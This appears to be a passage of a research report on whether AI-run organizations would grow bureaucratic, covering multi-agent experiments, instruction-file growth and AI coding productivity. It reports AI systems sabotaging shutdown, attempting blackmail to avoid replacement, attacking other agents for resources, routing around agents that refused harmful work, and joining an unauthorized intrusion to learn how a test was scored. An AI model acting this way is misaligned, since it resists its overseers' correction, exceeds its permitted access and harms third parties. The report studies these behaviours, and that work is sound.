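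The best size is very sensitive to *y* when *y* is close to 1. An increase in *y* from 0.97 to 0.99 would raise it from 57 to 174. When *y* is above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, and only demand for its products limits its size. Imas and colleagues point out that a small improvement in coordination could therefore reorganize an industry, even if the improvement were too small to show up on a benchmark.

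They argue that copies of one AI model might pass this threshold. People have limited attention and memory, lose detail when they hand over work, and have careers to consider. Copies have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They can pass on all their working files instead of a summary and pursue a common objective.

Hadfield and Koh made a similar case a year earlier. They wrote that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI," and that designers could in principle choose rewards that prevent shirking, which would make much monitoring unnecessary. Andrew Koh co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for the idea. But Downs also thought a bureau is cheaper to run when its members share goals, and he observed that bureaus use selective recruitment and ideology to create shared goals. A company that copies an agent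 would get some of the same benefit without recruiting anyone.

Current evidence is mostly against the idea that AI teams are free of these limits. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling a team would then increase its output by only about 40 to 60 percent. With these values for *y* in the example, the best size would be between two and five agents, although the value of 1.75 for *φ* is only illustrative. Imas and colleagues caution that Ord's estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite experiments in which AI teams lost information during handoffs and failed to check results.

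### Identical copies with different goals

Staffing a company with identical copies of one agent removes the conflicts that come from different personalities and careers, but not those the company creates by giving the copies separate targets. When a chess program plays a copy of itself, both sides have the same weights, yet each wins only if the other loses. Two copies managing a company's perfume and handbag lines could likewise work against each other if each were scored on its own line's profit.

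Another problem with giving every copy the same objective is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they are copies that always miss the same errors, one in ten does. Hadfield and Koh warn that correlated mistakes could make a whole economy more fragile. Within one organization, copies might all accept an obsolete rule for the same bad reason, leaving no colleague to challenge it.

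Better coordination among AI agents could also make firms smaller. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that agents will reduce the cost of combining services from different companies. Linking 100 services directly to one another requires 4,950 connections, while linking each to a shared standard requires only 100. A company could then buy specialized work from outside instead of organizing it in-house. Klein and Wieczorek founded a business in this field. Their prediction depends on the cost of checking the combined work staying low as more services take part, and on no single company gaining control of the shared standard.

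The two papers differ partly because they focus on different costs. Firms should grow if AI mainly makes internal coordination cheaper, and shrink if it mainly makes dealing with other firms cheaper.

Neither prediction is about aging. The formula for the best size contains no term for time, so a new firm and a fifty-year-old firm, each with 57 copies, would be equally productive if their abilities were the same. A firm could grow past the human limit on size and still accumulate obsolete rules. Size might also speed up aging indirectly, because a few giant AI firms might face little competition, and competition slowed the fall in Tobin's q with age in Loderer and colleagues' data.

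### Assumptions that remain untested

Each result depends on an assumption that its author did not establish. Pinter assumes that agents value a proxy score and that its weight stays fixed. Imas and colleagues combine attention, communication and conflicting incentives into a single number, *y*, and describe the exact form of their example as a little ad hoc. The safety-margin example assumes that nobody charges units for the money they hold. An organization could change that rule quickly, but nobody yet knows how to give copies of a model a particular value of *y*.

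The models also treat an agent as pursuing a stable objective. Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists can take this for granted. Developers specify rewards incompletely, so even if an agent is optimizing something, they can't be sure what. By 2025, some experiments had found that language models made consistent choices, much like textbook economic agents, while other research had challenged the idea that their preferences were stable.

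The assumption that AI staff would want nothing for themselves is uncertain too. An agent could resist replacement without wanting a salary, since staying in operation can help it complete its task. Language models also learn from text by people who want security and status, and may have picked up some of the same habits. Hadfield and Koh cite safety tests in which one model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism and another tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. If such behavior persisted in ordinary work, an AI manager could become entrenched much as a human manager can, whether it valued its position or only needed it to finish the job.

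## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can compare a team of AI agents with a single copy of the same model to see how working together affects performance. In these comparisons, teams do much better on some tasks and much worse on others, and a team can lose track of a requirement that a single agent would have followed.

### Twelve tasks that set profit against harm

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with AI organizations on 12 business tasks, in each of which the most profitable solution would harm somebody. An AI organization is a team of agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

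Ten of the tasks were requests to a consulting firm, based on conduct that American regulators had punished. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 percent and mentions that poor and minority customers bring in the most money, because they often refinance or pay late fees. The firm's managers, specialists and interns were agents that emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. Seven AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics grade measured how well a proposal followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

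The other two tasks involved programming and had measurable results. One team wrote software to choose the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false articles tended to be more popular. Another wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager agent divided the work among programming agents, which had to approve each other's code.

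Shen and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair to the single agent. In the consulting tasks, they listed the organization's roles in its instructions and asked it to simulate a discussion among them. In the programming tasks, they let it take more steps.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better at business than single agents but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics in the consulting tasks. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received nearly perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. For example, single agents' proposals for growing a social media company averaged 6.53 on ethics, while the organizations' proposals averaged 3.41.

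AI graders might prefer cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from single agents averaged 0.72 and those from organizations averaged 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study couldn't measure how much raters agreed.

### How a requirement gets lost

One agent working alone refused the bank's request and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. It scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. An organization of agents proposed finding profitable borrowers in postal areas with low household incomes, and scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Some agents in the organization had raised ethical concerns, but these led only to an added section about documenting the business reasons in case regulators objected.

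Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why this happened. Agents with broad roles often raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did not consider ethics. Agents that objected or refused had little effect, because the others stopped emailing them and passed their work to agents willing to continue.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each agent refuses a harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single agent then stops the work with probability *p*, but an organization of *n* agents that can work around refusals stops only if all of them refuse, which has probability

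pⁿ.

If a single agent refuses half of the time, an organization of five that can bypass objectors refuses only when all five do, or about 3 percent of the time. Copies of one model would probably refuse the same requests, which would make the difference between the organization and a single agent smaller. Bypassing an objector avoids the kind of delay that vetoes caused at IBM, but it also removes a safeguard.

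The news task shows how an organization can lose a requirement without any disagreement. The instructions set a limit of 5 percent on false articles, and one agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal. Another agent wrote the ranking formula:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

An article with a misinformation score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 gets a priority of 0.87. A reliable article with a misinformation score of 0.1 and the same confidence gets 0.31. The program used this formula to choose what to recommend, though it would have made sense for listing the articles that fact-checkers should look at first. As a result, 88 percent of the program's recommendations were false, compared with 20 percent in the single agent's version. The program also attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's version.

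Agents reviewing a colleague's work did not reliably catch such mistakes. In another run, an agent developed a balanced ranking method but then approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. Shen and colleagues report that simply adding reviews did not close the gap.

### Ninety organizations and four other models

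To test whether the result depended on how they had designed their consulting firm, Shen and colleagues generated 90 others with 3 to 16 agents. Some had a hierarchy, some routed messages through a central agent, and others had a flat or random structure. They also varied the mix of specialists and generalists. None of this changed the results much, although firms with a hierarchy or a central agent did slightly worse on both business and ethics.

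The agents' instructions mattered more. Some organizations included agents that had been told to ignore ethics. The best combinations of business and ethics scores came from organizations where all the agents or none of them had these instructions. Adding a few of these agents to an ordinary organization lowered its ethics score without raising its business score proportionally.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the average ethics gap between single agents and organizations shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task, on a scale from 0 to 1. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because single agents and organizations improved by the same amount. A few Opus 4.5 organizations still produced proposals for an auto plant and an election campaign that had very low ethics scores.

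The organizations' business advantage in consulting also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06. The single agents' scores barely changed, so the organizations became less effective by this measure. Much of their earlier advantage probably came from willingness to do what the client asked rather than from better teamwork.

Results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar gap to Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organization, and did at least as well at business when working alone. GPT-5-mini often did better at business when working alone, because its agents in organizations failed to send emails or formatted them incorrectly. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models by OpenAI's own published rules, single agents did better on ethics in only some of the scenarios. Organizations of AI agents are therefore only sometimes less ethical than the agents in them, but testing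 the agents one at a time would miss those cases.

### Why teams fail at ordinary work

Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflicted. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary work in programming, mathematics and general assistance. They collected 1,642 records from seven publicly available systems. The systems failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks.

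Six experts read 150 of the records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and used them to define 14 kinds of failure. An AI model then labeled the full collection. Its labels matched the experts' 94 percent of the time in a test.

| Group of failures | Share of all failures | Most common kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%) |
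| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the work | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) |

Very few of these failures look like office politics. Agents withheld important information in 0.85 percent of cases and ignored a colleague's input in 1.9 percent. The withholding was not necessarily deliberate. In one case, an agent with access to a phone's functions didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed. The supervisor didn't ask, and kept trying to log in with the wrong one.

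Some failures depended on who had the authority to decide. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, and its chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Clarifying the roles to give the chief executive the final say helped raise ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a check of the finished program against the purpose of the task raised the rate by 15.6 points. Earlier checks had been superficial. For instance, a chess program passed because its code ran, although it didn't follow the rules of chess.

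These improvements came from reorganizing the agents without changing the model, so the organization caused at least some of the failures. For most of the failures, the evidence that teamwork was the cause is weaker, because Cemri and colleagues did not give the same tasks to single agents for comparison, and one model working alone can also repeat itself or stop too early. The models were also fairly old, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

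*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar errors in teams that had to estimate probabilities. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

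### When another agent makes things worse

A fair test of teamwork has to give a single agent as much computing power as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six sets of tasks. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. A centralized team had a coordinator, a decentralized team discussed the task until its agents agreed, and a hybrid team had a coordinator but also let agents talk to each other.

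The results depended mostly on the task. The table gives average success rates for financial analysis and for a planning task in which agents had to craft objects in Minecraft.

| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent team | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Centralized team | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Decentralized team | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Hybrid team | 60.4% | 34.6% |

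Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Dividing a fixed budget makes this worse. Suppose a single agent has 12 steps, while each agent in a team of three has 4. The single agent can finish a task that takes 6 steps in a row, but nobody in the team can finish it without handing over the work. Each handover requires a message, which uses part of the budget and may leave something out.

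On the other four sets of tasks, the best team was at most about 9 percent better than the single agent, while the worst was up to 35 percent worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45 percent of the time, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still takes effort. That threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains about 37 percent of the variation in performance. On office tasks, a decentralized team did slightly better than the single agent even though the single agent already completed 63 percent of them.

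If the pattern holds, teams will lose some of their advantage on today's tasks as individual models improve. Companies may still use teams for harder tasks that no single agent can do well.

One number from this research is easy to misread. Imas and colleagues cite it for the claim that uncoordinated teams amplify errors up to 17.2 times. That number is an estimate of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not of the number of wrong answers. For wrong answers, the ratio is

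(1 − team's success rate)/(1 − single agent's success rate).

The error ratio is 0.830/0.432, or about 1.9, for the independent team in the planning task. It is 0.369/0.651, or about 0.57, for the centralized team in financial analysis, so that team made fewer errors. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3.

A Stanford study also found little benefit from teamwork when single agents and teams had the same computing budget. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents*, the study compared a single agent with five team designs on two sets of reasoning problems, and the single agent almost always did at least as well as the best team. The single agent had more trouble with long contexts, where it is harder for models to separate relevant information from the rest. This exception matters for large organizations because their records are far too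 long for one agent to read at once.

Returns also diminish as teams grow. Toby Ord estimates that ten agents produce 3 to 5 times as much as one, and a hundred produce 9 to 23 times as much. Imas and colleagues report that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. They also cite a September 2026 interview in which OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Agents trained as a team can easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the work.

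Newer models have improved some results without removing the problem. But Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and the main tests by Shen and Kim and their colleagues included no 2026 models. The strongest current models might coordinate better than the ones tested.

### Adding instead of removing

AI staff could also let rules accumulate if they tended to add things rather than remove them, as the GPT models did in Uhler and colleagues' study. In 2024, Santagata and De Nobili tested several language models on tasks that could be solved either way. For example, "abb" becomes a palindrome if one adds an *a* at the end or removes the one at the start. Llama 3.1 added letters about 98 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose to add a brick about 76 percent of the time when it had to balance a Lego tower.

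These were small puzzles, and the models in the 2024 study are now old. An agent reviewing a rulebook might behave differently, especially if it were told to look for rules to remove. But the bank proposal suggests that the habit can affect more realistic work, since the organization responded to ethical objections by adding documentation instead of dropping the plan to target poor areas.

### Tests of self-protection and resource gathering

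In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had conflicting instructions, because they were also supposed to finish the problems. When the instructions stated that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade later found that some models interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions, in up to 97 percent of runs under some conditions. The rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions and how strongly they suggested self-preservation.

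In 2025, Anthropic tested self-protection in a fictional company. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and had compromising information about the manager responsible. It attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs. When Anthropic asked the model to consider whether the scenario was real, it attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded the scenario was a test. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures do not show how often it would attempt blackmail in ordinary work.

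Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied how AI agents gathered resources in a simulated world. The agents needed energy to survive but weren't told to try to survive. Some models attacked other agents for energy, doing so more than 80 percent of the time when it was extremely scarce. Many agents also abandoned a task when completing it meant crossing a deadly area. The agents may have been imitating survival stories and games in their training data, and competing for energy to survive is a poor model of competing for a departmental budget. A closer test of internal rent-seeking would let agents request computing power they don't need, and vary whether its cost affects their score.

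### What caused the failures

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes failures of unreliable agents from cases where agents competently pursue their own goals. Most of the coordination failures are failures of reliability. Agents gain nothing by repeating a step or failing to check a colleague's evidence, so self-interest is an unlikely cause.

The self-protection tests are the best evidence for something like personal interest in AI agents, but they don't show that the agents value staying in operation for its own sake. In the math test, the agent could have been trying to finish the problems. If a clear statement of priorities stops the interference, the cause is better described as a local objective than as personal interest.

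Local objectives also explain much of what Shen and colleagues found, but the owners had not necessarily set bad targets. The original instructions for the news task included the limit on false articles. The agents lost that limit when they divided the work, so the structure created the narrow objectives. Repeating the limit in every assignment might help, although doing so for every value a company's owners care about would be harder.

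The clearest evidence that structure affects performance comes from ChatDev, where changing the final decision step and adding a check improved results with the same model. The planning results also reflect structure, because all the agents were trying to make the same object and a single agent succeeded more often. A better target or less selfish agents would not have reduced the number of handovers.

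### Runs that start without a past

All of these team experiments test coordination, not aging. A run typically lasts hours at most, and the next one starts with fresh agents that have no old rules to follow, outdated code to maintain or past success to protect. Any poor performance therefore cannot be the result of decay, although poor coordination might make later decay worse.

Imas and colleagues cite evidence that AI-run stores do worse over long periods unless their designers give them substantial support. In one of the works they cite, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had an agent manage a vending machine over many simulated days in a simulation called Vending-Bench. The agent could save notes, but every model they tested had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant exchanges. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's working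 memory filling up. Newer models have run the business at a profit for a simulated year.

A sclerotic company usually remembers its procedures very well but has trouble changing them, so an agent that forgets its orders is unreliable rather than rigid. Testing for rigidity would require an AI organization that keeps its rules, notes, code and division of work through several hundred tasks. Researchers could then give a new kind of task to this organization and to an identical one without the history. If the older organization adapted more slowly, they could delete its rules but keep its notes, or do the reverse, to find out which was responsible. Because both organizations would have the same size, staff and market, researchers could isolate the effect of age, which they cannot do with company records.

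## AI agents observed at work

Software development is the most advanced use of AI agents so far, and programmers' tools record every change to a program. Researchers can therefore look in real work for early symptoms of sclerosis, such as activity that outgrows output and rules that nobody removes. But most of these records cover months, not decades. People also still set the agents' goals and decide what to keep, so any symptoms could come from the people as well as the agents.

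### More code than software

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The study also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By this stricter measure, the tools increased pull requests 1.46-fold.

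More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software for users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

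| Measure | After adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of these apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps might be poor, or people might need longer to find them.

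### Make-work or a queue for review

Parkinson claimed that officials make work for each other. Agents might do the same by writing code that other agents must review and correct. In popular projects on GitHub, agents wrote 72 percent of the 39,122 review comments on agents' pull requests, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only by a factor of 1.7. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, although some of the increase may reflect developers switching from another tool.

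A simpler explanation is that agents write code faster than people can check it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally in a single step of production, this gives

output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *x* is the amount of code and *h* is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. If code increases to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

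Releases could be lagging behind commits because of a bottleneck or because most of the new code is useless make-work, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. Counting releases would also understate the gain if each release now contains more changes than before.

In the company's records, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers were therefore probably not just splitting their work into smaller pieces or making trivial changes to reach the target. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

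The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. If the agents had been creating work by making mistakes, their pull requests would probably have needed more rounds.

The company handled the queue mainly by reducing human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became more superficial, with the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer falling from 39 to 21 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure would miss damage that appears slowly.

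Human review has also declined in public AI projects as automation has increased, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). AI-assisted pull requests were less likely than others to get a human review, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it.

The evidence for a review bottleneck is better than the evidence for make-work. The bottleneck is structural, because even agents with no ambitions would produce more code than a fixed number of people could read, and a new company could have the same problem as an old one.

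The company found that adopting AI increased developers' pull requests by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12 percent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Old code may slow agents down as it does people, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference.

### Instructions that nobody deletes

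Many software projects include a file of instructions, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. It might tell the agent to run certain tests or follow a naming convention. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files. A typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every type of file. In a sample of 100 changes that the researchers read, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

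Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over the file's recorded life. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no clear pattern in when or how often people changed such files, but a file can keep growing even if people change it at irregular times.

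A rulebook eventually levels off if people repeal a constant share of its rules each year. Chakrabarti found that this share isn't constant for agents' instructions, because people become less likely to delete an instruction as it gets older. Suppose a new instruction has a 6 percent chance of deletion the next time someone changes the file, and this chance falls by a fifth with each later change, close to the rate he estimates. The chance that it survives every later change is

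(1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.06 × 0.8)(1 − 0.06 × 0.8²)…,

which comes to about 74 percent. If people add five instructions with each change, the file will eventually grow by about 3.7 instructions every time, without limit. If the chance of deletion had stayed at 6 percent, the file would have leveled off at about 83 instructions.

According to Chakrabarti, instructions become less likely to be deleted because people forget why they were added. Two instructions may cover the same requirement, so removing either one does no harm but removing both does. Someone who doesn't know why the instructions are there would have to test every combination to be certain which are unnecessary, and the median file, with 39 instructions, has about 550 billion combinations. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which makes sense if they remembered why they had added them.

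Alternatively, bad instructions may disappear early, leaving old ones that are mostly good. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and found that it fit the data poorly, but his evidence from real projects is correlational.

He therefore ran an experiment in which one AI model, the maintainer, wrote instructions for another model doing a writing task. He hid the task's requirements, such as the number of paragraphs, from the maintainer. After each round, the maintainer received only vague complaints, then added or removed instructions. After 51 rounds, the files contained 211 percent more instructions than the reference set. When the maintainer could leave notes explaining why each instruction existed, the excess was 1.4 percent. The writing model met 44 percent of the hidden requirements with or without the notes.

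In a shorter version without notes, Claude Opus 5, the most capable maintainer, finished with 6.7 times as many instructions as the reference set. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 finished with 1.7 times as many. More capable AI staff might therefore accumulate rules faster.

These maintainers had no jobs or authority to protect, so the experiment is good evidence that rules can accumulate without self-interest. It is weaker evidence for why notes help, because unrelated notes kept the files just as short, although the writing model met fewer requirements with them. The result also comes from small tasks in a single researcher's preprint.

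In real projects, rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file accounted for two-thirds of the instructions removed. Schulz had recommended abandoning organizational rules wholesale like this, but the files immediately started growing again, faster than before. In 11 projects that Chakrabarti tested, agents also met fewer of the projects' requirements with the rewritten files than with the old ones. The people who rewrote the files had probably removed some instructions that were still needed.

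### Whether the instructions help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents the same tasks with and without instruction files. The files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed, but they raised the cost by more than 20 percent on average. Agents did better with files written by developers than with files written by AI.

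The agents followed the instructions, and the added cost came from more testing and exploration. This extra work may have had benefits the tests did not measure, such as code that better matches a project's conventions. Other research is mixed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites one study that found agents with such files finished faster and another that identified "context rot," in which a file's instructions go out of date as the code changes.

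The harness, the software that sends an agent's model its instructions and lets it use tools, can also become less efficient with age. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. The latest releases processed about 668,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, up from about 391,000 in the first nine. The share of tasks solved showed no significant upward trend. It averaged 30.5 percent and peaked at 39 percent in an early release.

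This is probably the clearest field evidence that part of an agent's surroundings gets worse with age, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. The harness developers' automated checks on their changes didn't measure how much text the agent processed, and in one case that amount rose by 52 percent overnight without triggering a warning. However, some changes added features that the 50 tasks didn't need, such as support for more languages. The study also tested only one harness in this way.

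### Duplication in AI-written code

Agents can also leave technical debt. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents wrote more redundant code than human developers did, repeating functions that already existed in another form. Reviewers did not penalize this, and responded less negatively to AI-generated pull requests than to human ones. An agent judged by whether its change works has little reason to look for existing code to reuse, and a hurried reviewer may not look either.

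*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a study in which AI-generated code had 63 percent more "code smells," or signs of poor design, than human code. It also cites a study that found AI tools sped up development only temporarily, as growing complexity slowed later work. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which tracked problems in 302,600 AI-written commits, also concluded that such code creates hidden maintenance work.

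Other results are less discouraging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found that, on several measures, quality differed more among agents than between agents and people. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. AI does seem to tend to duplicate code, but it isn't clear that AI-written code generally ages worse. Ninety days is too short to find out, because technical debt can take years to slow a project down.

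### The July 2026 intrusion

The closest AI agents have come to collective action outside a laboratory simulation was in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 of them on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as an example of what can go wrong when many agents interact without tight organizational control.

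METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

This only partly fits the definition of a distributional coalition. The agents acted together, and an outside company bore much of the cost. But learning how a test is scored doesn't necessarily win the agents a larger share of anything. Their behavior is closer to that of divisions that create influence costs by tailoring their forecasts to headquarters.

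Still, more than half of the agents took part. Olson would have expected most members of such a large group to free ride, since each agent could use what the others learned without helping them. The turnout is consistent with the idea that agents have no reason to free ride if effort doesn't lower their scores. But similar agents may also have responded to the same messages in the same way, without weighing what they would gain by joining.

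This group existed for only days and had no lasting privilege to defend, unlike the coalitions that Olson blamed for sclerosis. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were acting on a local objective, which was to get information about their own scores. A company that kept agents running for years and let them communicate freely might give such a group more time to become entrenched.

### Claims of flatter companies

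Some companies say AI lets them work with fewer managers. Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, and its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told staff that the company needed fewer layers to keep up with the changes AI was bringing. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were about culture and not really driven by AI, at least for now. Imas and colleagues describe a labor market with flatter organization charts but steady or rising demand for experienced managers.

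The chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff to prove that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people, according to a 2025 CNBC report cited by He and colleagues. The rule could limit the growth in subordinates that Parkinson described, although managers could ask for more AI agents instead.

These are companies' own statements, and executives have reason to present job cuts as modernization. Checking them would require records of who reported to whom before and after the change, and of who now makes the decisions departed managers used to make.

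The best measurements are of managers' work rather than the number of managers. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised managers' pull requests by about 86 percent, a larger increase than for any other group. Managers who had written little code were apparently writing it again. That might let a company combine the jobs of manager and engineer, but the study didn't measure whether the company removed any layers of management.

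Removing a layer of managers also doesn't necessarily remove their approval steps. Software may take those over, as it took over much of this company's code review.
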